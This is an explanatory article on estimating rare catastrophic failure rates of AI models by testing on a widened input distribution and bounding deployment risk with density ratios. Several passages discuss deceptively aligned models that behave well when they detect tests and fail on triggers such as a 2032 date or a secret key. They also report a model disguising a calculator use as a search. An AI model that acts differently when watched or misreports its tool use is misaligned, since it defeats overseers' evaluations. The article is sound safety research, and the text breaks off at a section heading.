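# Widening the test distribution so that a safety guarantee covers rare inputs

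## What a test on one set of inputs guarantees

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it on a sample of inputs and count how often it does something unacceptable. These inputs are drawn from a probability distribution, and the count is evidence only about how the model behaves on that distribution. If some kind of input is very unlikely to be drawn, the model could fail on every input of that kind and the count would hardly change.

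For most failures this is tolerable, because developers can notice a problem after release and correct it. Some failures are too harmful to allow even once. For these, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, have proposed testing on a wider distribution and estimating how often the model fails there. The wider distribution gives some probability to the rare inputs that ordinary tests leave out. The failure rate will usually be far too small to measure by counting failures, so the proposal also requires better ways of estimating it.

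### The engineering assistant

The running example in this work comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), a post by Mark Xu. A powerful AI engineering assistant receives a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. People want its help with all sorts of projects, but they want it never to suggest anything that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. Xu calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Under this strict definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

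An *input* is everything the model receives before it acts: the request, the conversation so far, the results that tools return, and the random bits that the software uses to sample the model's output. The definition includes the random bits because language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce many harmless answers and then a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found many prompts with a small but non-zero probability of a harmful output, including jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) that the model usually refused. With the random bits included, each input leads to exactly one output, which either is or isn't catastrophic.

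A *catastrophe detector*, $C$, is a procedure that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Xu assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that a useful assistant can exist which never sets it off. He also assumes that developers can use the detector during training but cannot afford to run it on everything the assistant produces afterwards. Without that last assumption there would be much less of a problem, since they could block whatever the detector flagged. (Even then, blocking an action might itself be disastrous in a situation with no safe fallback.)

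A *failing input* is one on which the model produces an output that the detector should label catastrophic. The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution $D$ is a failing input. With a detector that makes no mistakes, this is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

A failure rate is defined only relative to a particular distribution of inputs. The *deployment distribution* gives the probability of each input reaching the model in real use. Nobody can write it down in full, because it depends on what users will ask and what the assistant's tools will find. The *evaluation distribution* is the one developers choose for checking the model.

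Suppose the assistant will answer one billion requests, and its developers will accept at most a 1% chance that any of them ends in catastrophe. The chance of at least one failure in $N$ requests is at most $N$ times the failure rate $p$, so $10^9 \times p \leq 0.01$ is enough. This gives $p \leq 10^{-11}$, or one failing input in a hundred billion. The 1% is a choice, and not an especially strict one for a catastrophe. A billion requests is also not a lot. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and at that rate a billion requests takes about ten hours.

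### What a clean test shows

The obvious way to check the assistant against this target is to draw $n$ inputs at random from the deployment distribution, or the best available copy of it, and look for failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ and drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3. If the developers see no failures, the strongest claim they can make with 95% confidence is that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

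Drug safety relies on the same "rule of three". When no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the researchers still may not call the risk zero, and, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, they take 3 divided by the number of patients as its upper limit. For the engineering assistant the rule gives these figures:

| Clean random draws | Upper limit on the failure rate | Catastrophes this still permits in a billion requests |
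|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 3 million |
| 1 million | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3 |
| 300 billion | $10^{-11}$ | 0.01 |

Only the last row meets the target. Direct testing would need about $3 \times 10^{11}$ clean draws, three hundred times the whole deployment. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate, which UNU puts at roughly 29,000 messages a second, that would take about four months, with the detector checking every output. The example already assumed that running the detector on even a billion outputs is impractical. A single failure would mean changing the model and starting again.

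Real tests fall near the top of the table. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use receive billions a day. OpenAI goes well beyond typical evaluation sets by replaying past ChatGPT conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply, so that the test inputs resemble real traffic. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The assistant's target rate is 500,000 times lower than that, and OpenAI recommends other tools for rarer failures.

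If a test on $n$ inputs finds no failures, that gives almost no information about how far the failure rate is below $1/n$. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the rate is well under $1/n$, the observed frequency is almost always zero, whether the true rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. For the assistant, a rate of $10^{-10}$ means about a 10% chance of catastrophe over its deployment, while $10^{-20}$ means practically none.

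### Why such rare failures matter

Wu and Hilton give three reasons to care about a behaviour so rare that it never appears in training or testing.

One difficulty is that a model may handle far more inputs in use than it saw in training, so training cannot be relied on to push the failure rate low enough. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim about its audience, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if that many people run AI agents continuously, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance will happen many times. In the assistant's smaller case, a failure rate of one in a billion gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. This holds even if the test inputs and the real ones come from the same distribution.

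The inputs a model meets in use usually differ from those on which developers trained or tested it. This difference, called *distribution shift*, can make a negligible failure much more frequent. Suppose an assistant fails only on one odd combination of specifications, which has a probability of $10^{-15}$ under the test distribution. No practical test would find it. If somebody then posts the combination online and a thousand people try it, it makes up a millionth of a billion requests. Attackers cause this kind of shift on purpose. Shift can also cause failures without an attacker, through goal misgeneralization, where a model has learned a goal that matches the intended one on the training inputs but differs from it elsewhere. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cites both attacks and goal misgeneralization as reasons to estimate rates as low as $10^{-9}$.

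Even a careful imitation of real traffic can give inaccurate failure rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later observed 35.2, a factor of 21. That was their worst miss, and most of their predictions were much closer. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as tools, and found that changes in what users wrote mattered less. Since tool results are part of the input, this too is distribution shift. Using a test failure rate to bound the rate in deployment requires a density-ratio bound, a cap on how much more likely any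 input is in deployment than in the test.

The third reason is that a model may be *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes it is in training or under test. Such a model creates its own distribution shift, because its bad behaviour depends on the difference between a test and real use. Whether any current model has such aims is a separate question, but the ability to tell tests from real use already exists. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.2 classified conversations, it labelled standard evaluation sets as tests almost 100% of the time and real traffic as tests only 5.4% of the time.

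Xu argues in a post for ARC that estimating small probabilities could expose a model like this. However good the model is at recognising tests, it will presumably sometimes mistake one for real use and act on its harmful aims. These mistakes may be so rare that no search finds one, but they still raise the failure rate above that of a benign model, because a catastrophic action is complicated and a benign model will not take one by accident. The estimate can therefore be rough, as long as it distinguishes a small probability from a far smaller one. The argument depends heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Wu and Hilton add that the definition would have to be very demanding, so that a model could not trigger it "by accident", or the method would raise false alarms about harmless models.

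### Average case, worst case and the search for failures

An average-case guarantee limits how badly a model does on average over some distribution, so it permits disasters if they are rare enough. A worst-case guarantee means that the model does not fail on any input $x$.

When no single action can do much damage, good average performance is enough. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, argues that developers in this setting don't need to worry about distribution shift. The model may behave poorly for a while when its inputs change, but developers can keep retraining it on the new data, and the total damage in the meantime stays small. Retraining would come too late if a single action could set off a doomsday device. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, draw the same line between a low-stakes regime and a high-stakes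 one, where the priority is avoiding the worst case.

Their proposal for high stakes, and the most common remedy in practice, is *adversarial training*, which searches for failing inputs, trains the model on them until it no longer fails, and repeats. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) describes an ideal version that runs the model in every possible environment before each real use. If any run ends in catastrophe, the procedure adds it to the training data with a penalty and begins again. Given a competent learner, this provably ends with a model that avoids catastrophe, but it is infeasible because the number of possible environments is exponentially large. Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second AI system that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The model may proceed once the adversary has failed a fixed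 number of times in a row. This version no longer guarantees safety, because real use may lead to a catastrophe that the adversary could not find.

A model may still fail in deployment after a search has found no failures. Xu lists ways this could happen with the engineering assistant. Ordinary users may wander into inputs that the search never considered. Attackers may look harder than the developers did, with more resources. The model may also have behaved well because it suspected it was in training. Wu and Hilton observe that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against another. An unsuccessful search also gives the developers no estimate of how often the model fails. If each attempt by the adversary has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, a million attempts will all fail 99.9% of the time, and the developers cannot then distinguish this model from one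 that never fails.

### Making the distribution "wide enough"

ARC's answer begins by treating a red team, meaning the people or programs that hunt for failing inputs, as a process that turns random choices into inputs. Any such process defines a distribution over inputs. Xu therefore asks how likely the process is to produce a failing input, rather than whether the team has found one. That probability may be well above zero even when the team has not yet found one.

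The second step is to choose the distribution with deployment in mind. The Alignment Research Center's 2024 follow-up post, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, proposes an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input that the model could meet in deployment. Developers would then estimate the failure rate on this distribution. That rate is an average-case quantity, but a low enough estimate also gives some worst-case assurance. If the model fails on an input that has probability $w$ under the wide distribution, the failure rate is at least $w$. An estimate that reliably puts the rate below $w$ therefore rules out failure on that input, even if nobody ever sampled it or thought of it. However, $w$ may be extremely small, and the estimate has to be accurate at that scale.

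In *Online Learning 2*, an earlier note on an idea of Jessica Taylor's that builds on Christiano's 2016 post, a learner trains on a guessed "risk distribution" that favours dangerous inputs. The guess may be poor, provided it contains a grain of truth, meaning a known minimum share of the real risk distribution. The number of training examples then depends on the size of that share rather than on how small the tolerated risk is. Finding such a guess could be very difficult, according to the note, and the same difficulty applies to choosing the wide distribution. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, by Evan Hubinger, applies Christiano's adversarial framework to deceptive models. "Relaxed" means that the adversary no longer has to produce a complete failing input, which may be impossible to construct. ARC expects its own estimates to be a form of this relaxation.

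The two posts of 2024 added a well-defined quantity to estimate and some modest first attempts at estimating it. In the experiments reported in the second post, Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers and outputs of a single token (a word or a piece of one). They chose outputs with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ so that they could check each estimate by brute force. Even the smallest of these probabilities is a hundred times the engineering assistant's target.

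## How a low failure rate on one distribution bounds another

The engineering assistant's target failure rate of $10^{-11}$ applies to deployment, but developers can only estimate failure rates on an evaluation distribution they choose. To bound the deployment rate using the evaluation rate, they need the density-ratio bound, $\kappa$.

### The inequality

Write $P(x)$ for the probability that a request in deployment is the input $x$, and $Q(x)$ for its probability under the evaluation distribution. Let $F$ be the set of failing inputs. The same model runs in both settings, so $F$ is the same set in both. Now suppose that $P(x) \leq \kappa\, Q(x)$ for every input $x$. Adding this up over the failing inputs gives

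$$P(F) = \sum_{x \in F} P(x) \;\leq\; \kappa \sum_{x \in F} Q(x) = \kappa\, Q(F).$$

The failure rate in deployment is therefore at most $\kappa$ times the failure rate under evaluation. The proof doesn't depend on which inputs fail, so developers can use the bound without having found any failures. If $\kappa$ is 100, the assistant meets its target when its failure rate on the evaluation distribution is at most $10^{-13}$.

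The inequality is standard in probability theory. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026), a paper in information theory, proves it in one line as the limiting case of a more general lemma. The importance sampling that Wu and Hilton tested uses the same ratio. They draw inputs from a different distribution and multiply each failure by $P(x)/Q(x)$, which recovers the original rate on average. The inequality replaces all the weights with the largest one. The result is looser, but developers need only a ceiling on the ratio, not its value for each input.

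No constant smaller than $\kappa$ works in general, because the inequality becomes an equality when all the failures fall on the input with the highest ratio. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves this for a version of the problem in which an agent acts over many steps, where the largest ratio is the smallest multiplier that works for every possible pattern of losses. If a particular model fails on other inputs, the true multiplier, $P(F)/Q(F)$, could be far below $\kappa$, but developers who haven't found any failing inputs can't count on that.

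Usually no modest $\kappa$ holds for every input. Developers can then set aside the inputs for which they cannot vouch, and write $\beta$ for the probability that a deployment request is one of these. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, so

$$P(F) \leq \kappa\, Q(F) + \beta.$$

For a whole deployment of $N$ requests, multiply by $N$, as in the derivation of the assistant's target:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ requests}] \leq N\,(\kappa\, Q(F) + \beta).$$

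The bound holds even when requests depend on one another, as long as $P$ is the average distribution over the $N$ requests. For example, users copy prompts from one another, and later turns of a conversation depend on earlier ones.

The requirement on $\beta$ is strict. For the assistant, $N\beta$ has to stay below 0.01 even if the $\kappa$ term is zero, so the chance that a billion requests include any input the evaluation didn't cover can be at most about 1%. A better estimate of $Q(F)$ doesn't loosen this requirement.

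### Why some probability for every input is not enough

If there are finitely many possible inputs, the Alignment Research Center's "wide enough" distribution always has a finite $\kappa$. If every input has probability at least $w$ under evaluation, $\kappa$ is at most $1/w$, because no input can have probability above 1 in deployment. But $1/w$ can be extremely large.

The uniform distribution over strings of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives every string a probability of about $10^{-470}$. If one string makes up a millionth of the assistant's requests, $\kappa$ is at least $10^{464}$. Developers would have to show that the failure rate on uniformly random strings is below $10^{-475}$.

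*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptively aligned model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose the evaluation distribution includes 2032 dates with probability $10^{-15}$. All real requests in 2032 have a 2032 date, so $\kappa$ for that year's traffic is at least $10^{15}$. A model that fails on every request in 2032 could therefore have an evaluation failure rate of only $10^{-15}$, far below the assistant's target.

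Without a limit on the ratio, no clever analysis of the test outputs can fill the gap. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares two models that behave identically unless the input contains a *trigger*, a feature on which one model's bad behaviour depends. The trigger has probability $\varepsilon$ under evaluation and $\delta$ in deployment. Unless one of the evaluator's $m$ draws happens to contain it, the two models' outputs look the same, and any estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. If the bad model always fails on the trigger and the good one never fails, the expected error is at least

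$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If a trigger has probability $10^{-9}$ under evaluation but appears in 1% of deployment requests, the error after a million draws is at least about 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 million failures in a billion requests. This limit applies to evaluators who see only the model's outputs. Methods that also use its weights may do better.

Srivastava also shows that a large gap between $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is unlikely to arise by chance. If triggers are picked at random, with each input having the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being one, their average share is $\varepsilon$ under any distribution, including deployment. A large gap requires something that links the failures to the difference between the two settings. In Srivastava's construction, that link is a secret key. Anyone who holds it in deployment can set off the behaviour at will, while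 an evaluator without it has practically no chance of doing so. Distribution shift can also create the link, as can a model that fails only when it detects signs of real use.

### Where widening the distribution saves samples

If $P(x) \leq \kappa\, Q(x)$ for every input $x$, then $\kappa$ is at least 1, because $P$ and $Q$ each sum to 1 over all inputs. $\kappa$ can equal 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

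This means that widening alone never lowers the number of clean draws needed by a test that counts failures. After $n$ clean draws from the evaluation distribution, the rule of three puts $Q(F)$ below $3/n$, and therefore the deployment failure rate below $3\kappa/n$, with 95% confidence. Bounding the deployment rate at $10^{-11}$ takes $3\kappa \times 10^{11}$ clean draws, which is $3 \times 10^{11}$ when the evaluation distribution matches deployment exactly and a hundred times more when $\kappa$ is 100.

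The gain comes from a region where the ratio is below 1. Suppose the developers think that catastrophe is most likely in requests that involve synthesising toxic chemicals, and that these will be one millionth of deployment. They draw 10% of the test from this region, with the same relative frequencies as in deployment, and the other 90% from ordinary requests. Every input in the region is then $\kappa = 10^{-6}/0.1 = 10^{-5}$ times as likely in deployment as in the test. For all other inputs, $\kappa$ is about $1/0.9$, or 1.11.

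Now the developers run three million draws and see no failures. $Q(F)$ is below $10^{-6}$ with 95% confidence, and multiplying by each ratio gives these bounds:

| Where the failures lie | $\kappa$ | Upper limit on their rate in deployment | Failures this permits in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the region, with frequencies inside it copied exactly | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-11}$ | 0.01 |
| In the region, with a mismatch of up to 100 inside it | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 1 |
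| Everywhere else | 1.11 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1,100 |

Inside the region, three million draws give as strong a guarantee as 300 billion ordinary draws would. Outside it, the guarantee is slightly weaker than that of an ordinary test of the same size. It still allows for 1,100 failures, which is far too many if they could be catastrophic.

The developers could go further and draw the whole test from the region. They would then need only 300,000 clean draws to bound failures there at $10^{-11}$, but would learn nothing about the rest of deployment. They could also add more regions, each with its own share of the test. If each share is proportional to the region's size, bounding the failures in each region at $10^{-11}$ takes a total of $3 \times 10^{11}$ clean draws times the fraction of deployment that the regions cover together. One region that covers a millionth of deployment takes 300,000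 draws, and ten thousand such regions, which cover 1% of deployment, take three billion. Covering all of deployment takes the full $3 \times 10^{11}$. Testing by region therefore takes far fewer draws only if catastrophes can happen in just a small part of deployment, and the developers know in advance which part that is.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's beliefs. Kaur considers a testing procedure that would provoke harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the unsafe model's harm rate on ordinary prompts is one in a thousand, a single run of this procedure gives as much evidence as about 4,400 of those prompts. Kaur therefore recommends making tests better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones rather than adding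 more prompts. One way to do this is to draw a tenth of the test prompts from a region where failures are suspected.

The second row of the table covers the case where the developers know what kind of request they are worried about but imitate it imperfectly. Some requests are up to 100 times as likely among the real requests of this kind that users will send as among the imitations, which raises the ratio from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$. Restoring the bound of $10^{-11}$ for the region now takes 300 million draws without a failure, still a thousand times fewer than a direct test would need.

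A mismatch of 100 is easy to reach with long inputs, because the ratios for individual tokens multiply. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) states that when two distributions each consist of independent parts, the divergences between the parts add up. The logarithm of the largest ratio is one such divergence, so the largest ratios multiply. If each token is up to 1.05 times as likely under the real distribution as under the imitation, the mismatch can reach about 130 after 100 tokens and $10^{21}$ after 1,000. Tokens in real text aren't independent, but if the ratio at each step is capped given all the preceding tokens, the caps multiply in the same way.

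### Weaker measures of closeness

A cap on every input's ratio is a strong requirement, and it would be convenient if a looser sense in which the two distributions are "close" would do. For very rare failures, most looser senses are nearly useless. Suppose the failure rate under evaluation is known to be $10^{-12}$:

| What developers know about the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ | Highest possible failure rate in deployment | Failures in a billion requests |
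|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | about 4% (the simple formula gives 6%) | 43 million |
| Mean square of 100 under evaluation | $10^{-5}$ | 10,000 |
| Maximum of 100 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.1 |

The *KL divergence* is the average of $\ln(P(x)/Q(x))$ over deployment inputs, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For a KL divergence $D$, a common shortcut bounds the deployment failure rate by $(D + \ln 2)/\ln(1/Q(F))$. Here that is $1.69/27.6$, or about 6%, and solving the exact condition numerically gives 4.3%. A small KL divergence allows such a large increase in the failure rate because logarithms grow slowly. If 4.3% of deployment consists of failing inputs, each 43 billion times as likely as under evaluation, those inputs add only about 1.05 nats to the average, since the logarithm of 43 billion is about 24.5. The remaining inputs lower the average slightly.

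This is awkward because KL divergence is the measure developers can most easily reduce. A language model learns to imitate real requests by minimising its log loss on them, and its excess loss over a perfect imitator is exactly the KL divergence between the real distribution and its own. Suwandi uses the same identity for models that predict an environment's responses. Over a request of 1,000 tokens, a divergence of one nat is a thousandth of a nat per token, which would be hard to notice on a training curve but still allows 43 million failures.

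The mean square of the ratio does better because it punishes large ratios much more heavily. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the deployment rate is at most the square root of the mean square times the evaluation rate, which is $\sqrt{100 \times 10^{-12}} = 10^{-5}$. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves the general form, using *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures indexed by an order $\alpha > 1$ that emphasise large ratios more as the order rises. If the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is $\ln 100$, the highest rate the bound allows is

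$$(100 \times 10^{-12})^{(\alpha - 1)/\alpha}.$$

The bound is $10^{-5}$ at order 2 (the mean-square case) and $10^{-9}$ at order 10. It reaches $10^{-10}$ only in the limit of infinite order, where the Rényi divergence becomes the logarithm of the maximum ratio.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) calls the bound from the maximum ratio much cruder than one that uses the best order for the event in question, and *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) likewise searches for a good order in its proofs. Choosing the order can help when all the orders are available. For example, suppose a ratio has a mean square of 100 and a maximum of a million. At an evaluation rate of $10^{-9}$, the mean square gives the better bound, about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ against $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-12}$, the maximum gives the better bound, $10^{-6}$ against $10^{-5}$. For rates as small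 as the assistant needs, the maximum is the better choice, provided that the developers know it.

Total variation distance, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The deployment failure rate is at most the evaluation rate plus this distance. For the assistant, the distance would have to be below $10^{-11}$. In the example with the suspect region it is about 0.1, because the test gives the region 10% of its draws and deployment gives it a millionth. The bound would therefore permit a failure rate of about 10%, even though no input is more than 1.11 times as likely in deployment as in the test. A wide distribution is meant to differ from deployment, as long as it does so by including too much.

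### The same condition in reinforcement learning and quantilizers

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through trial and error, when researchers learn from data collected by one policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then run a different one. The *concentrability coefficient*, $\kappa$, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy reaches a situation to how often the old one does. Suwandi proves that if a predictor's error under the data-collecting policy is $\eta$, measured as a KL divergence, then its error under the new policy is at most $\kappa\eta$. If the new policy can reach a situation that the old one never does, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

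Suwandi's repair resembles the $\beta$ term. For any threshold $c$, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most the probability of entering a situation whose ratio exceeds $c$, plus a term that grows with the square root of $c\eta$. Raising $c$ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and both are necessary. Developers can treat the failure bound the same way, by setting aside every input whose ratio exceeds $c$ and choosing the $c$ that gives the lowest total. This also explains why KL divergence does so badly. With a divergence of 1 nat, inputs with ratios in the tens of billions can still make up about 4% of deployment, and no sensible threshold eliminates them.

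In a *quantilizer*, the designer sets $\kappa$ directly. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to agents that pick whichever action scores highest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people usually take, ranks them by expected payoff, and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q$ at 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. If people cause a certain harm once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand. A smaller $q$ gives higher-scoring actions but a weaker guarantee. The developers of the engineering assistant are in a harder position, because they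 control only the evaluation distribution, while users and attackers decide much of the other distribution.

### What the inequality assumes

The algebra is short because the assumptions do most of the work. There are five, and each can fail.

An estimate applies only to one set of weights running with one set of sampling rules, so the model must stay fixed. If the developers retrain the assistant, or give it a memory that changes its weights, the set of failing inputs changes and they need a new estimate. An update can also change the deployment distribution, since the assistant's actions influence which tool results it sees next. Suwandi notes that an agent that plans with a learned model may head for situations where the model's predictions are too optimistic, which can be situations the training data rarely covered. An update can therefore raise $\kappa$ even if it leaves the set of failing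 inputs unchanged.

The input must include everything the output depends on, including any random bits. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found prompts that models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with under the same settings, so a tester who tries each prompt only once or twice may record these as safe. Random bits don't increase $\kappa$ if the software draws them the same way in testing and deployment, because the ratio of their probabilities is then 1. Tools, system prompts, dates and conversation histories are harder to match. The ratio for a prompt is an average of the ratios for the complete inputs that contain it, so a developer who calculates $\kappa$ from prompts alone may underestimate it but can't overestimate it. If every test runs in a sandbox without a payment tool, and some real requests come with one,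 then $\kappa$ is infinite however well the prompts match.

The bound holds only if being tested doesn't change the model's behavior. A model can react to a test only through its input, so if the input includes everything the model receives, this is part of the coverage problem. The test distribution gives no probability to realistic inputs that lack the giveaway, meaning whatever reveals the test, so those inputs count toward $\beta$. But the model may notice giveaways that the developers missed.

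The bound depends on how reliably the detector catches catastrophes. If its chance of catching each one is at least some known $d$, the rate of flagged outputs is at least $d\,Q(F)$, so developers can divide the flagged rate by $d$ to get an upper bound on $Q(F)$. With $d$ at 1% and $\kappa$ at 100, the flagged rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$. If the detector has no chance of catching some catastrophes, no flagged rate is low enough. The Alignment Research Center worries about this case because its default plan uses a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one, which might know what the weaker one can't recognise. False alarms raise the estimate, so the bound still holds, but they can make a harmless model look dangerous. According to Kaur's analysis, a measured harm rate depends on the model, the testing procedure and the scoring rule together, so a stricter judge can raise it without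 any change in the model.

Finally, developers must know $\kappa$ without knowing the deployment distribution. This is the hardest assumption to check, and it is easy to misjudge. OpenAI's replay method underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, so $\kappa$ was at least 21 in that case. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolate from the risk scores of test inputs to the worst score in deployment. When the deployment inputs included toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The problem arises when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, so a larger evaluation set of the same kind would not have helped. Kaur therefore lists a representative test distribution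 and a large enough sample as separate requirements.

In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher, gives an example of why the ratio is so hard to estimate. Suppose a model fails on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property shows up in 2 of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, all three coincide with probability $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or $8 \times 10^{-12}$, just inside the assistant's target. If the same rude people write all of these prompts, the probability could be as high as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and an evaluation distribution that assumes independence could underestimate it by a factor of up to 25 million. The correlation is a fact about the world rather than the model, and if the model can search the web, its behaviour also depends on what it finds there. ARC's agenda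 has developed considerably since he wrote, as its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out, but a better way of estimating $Q(F)$ would not reveal how users' habits are correlated.

Logs of real requests are of limited help, because the rule of three applies to $\beta$ as well. Suppose developers can recognise every uncovered input and find none in the logs of a billion past requests. They can then put $\beta$ below $3 \times 10^{-9}$, which is 300 times the assistant's target of $10^{-11}$, and even that bound assumes that future users resemble past ones. For a target this low, the evidence for $\kappa$ and $\beta$ has to come mostly from an argument about what can reach the model and from how the developers built the evaluation distribution.

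## Building the wider distribution

The way developers build the evaluation distribution determines which rare inputs it covers and how much probability each one gets. The constructions below differ mainly in how much developers must know beforehand. It helps to compare them by $w$, the probability that the test gives to one particular input, because a larger $w$ makes estimation easier.

### Mixing in situations that developers can name

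The most direct way to widen the test is to keep ordinary requests as the bulk of it and reserve a share for known rare situations, such as requests that involve toxic chemicals, or tool results in which an attacker has planted instructions. Suppose the developers of the engineering assistant list 1,000 such situations and divide a tenth of the test equally among them, so that each gets a share of $10^{-4}$. Even if every request in deployment belonged to one of these situations, the density-ratio bound $\kappa$ would be only 10,000, as long as the test imitates the requests within each situation well. The assistant would then meet its target with an evaluation failure rate of $10^{-15}$.

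The same arithmetic holds for any mixture. If a distribution makes up a share $s$ of the test, every input is at least $s$ times as likely in the test as under that distribution alone, so the guarantee is at most a factor of $1/s$ weaker than if the whole test used that distribution. Developers who cannot choose between ten constructions can give each a tenth of the test, and the guarantee will be at most ten times weaker than if they had used only the best one.

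Mixing covers only the inputs on the list, and past failures are a doubtful guide to which inputs belong there. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts", real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues tested whether this set could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common in a new model. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The set predicted the direction correctly in 7 of them, about what chance would give, while replaying ordinary conversations did so in 12. The prompts may still be useful for stress tests.

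### Noise around ordinary requests

Noise reaches inputs that nobody has listed. Take an ordinary request of 100 tokens. With probability 0.1, and independently for each token, replace the token with one drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. A token then stays the same with probability 0.9 and becomes any particular other token with probability $0.1/50{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. (The redraw can also return the original token, but this is rare enough to ignore.) The probability of arriving at one specific string that differs in $d$ places is

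$$(2 \times 10^{-6})^d \times 0.9^{100-d}.$$

| Tokens changed | Probability of one specific result | Share of all noisy draws with this many changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.003% |
| 1 | $5.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.03% |
| 5 | $1.4 \times 10^{-33}$ | 3.4% |
| 10 | $7.8 \times 10^{-62}$ | 13% |
| 20 | $2.3 \times 10^{-118}$ | 0.1% |

An input five tokens away from a given request therefore gets about $10^{-33}$ of the probability that the request had before the noise. Draws with five changes are common, but they are spread over $2.4 \times 10^{31}$ different strings.

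Noise also takes probability away from ordinary requests. Each keeps only $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ of its original probability, so $\kappa$ for ordinary traffic can be as high as 38,000. Leaving half of the test free of noise limits $\kappa$ for these requests to at most 2.

Tuning the noise level does little to raise the probability of distant strings. Halving it to 0.05 makes an input five tokens away only about five times as likely. Nearly all of the reduction in probability comes from the size of the vocabulary, since each changed token has to match one choice in 50,000. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Xu suggests having other AI systems modify the inputs instead. If such a system chose among 100 plausible replacements for each token, an input five tokens away would have a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$, a gain of thirteen orders of magnitude. However, replacements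 the system rates as implausible would get almost no probability.

Another drawback of random replacement is that ten random tokens in a hundred make a request look corrupted, so any capable model can tell that no user wrote it. Xu accepts that the failures found this way may be highly unrealistic and make up only a small fraction of those that matter in practice. He still thinks that making a model safer on noisy inputs might make it safer on real ones, but this depends on how training generalises and does not follow from the density-ratio inequality.

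### All strings, equally likely or weighted by simplicity

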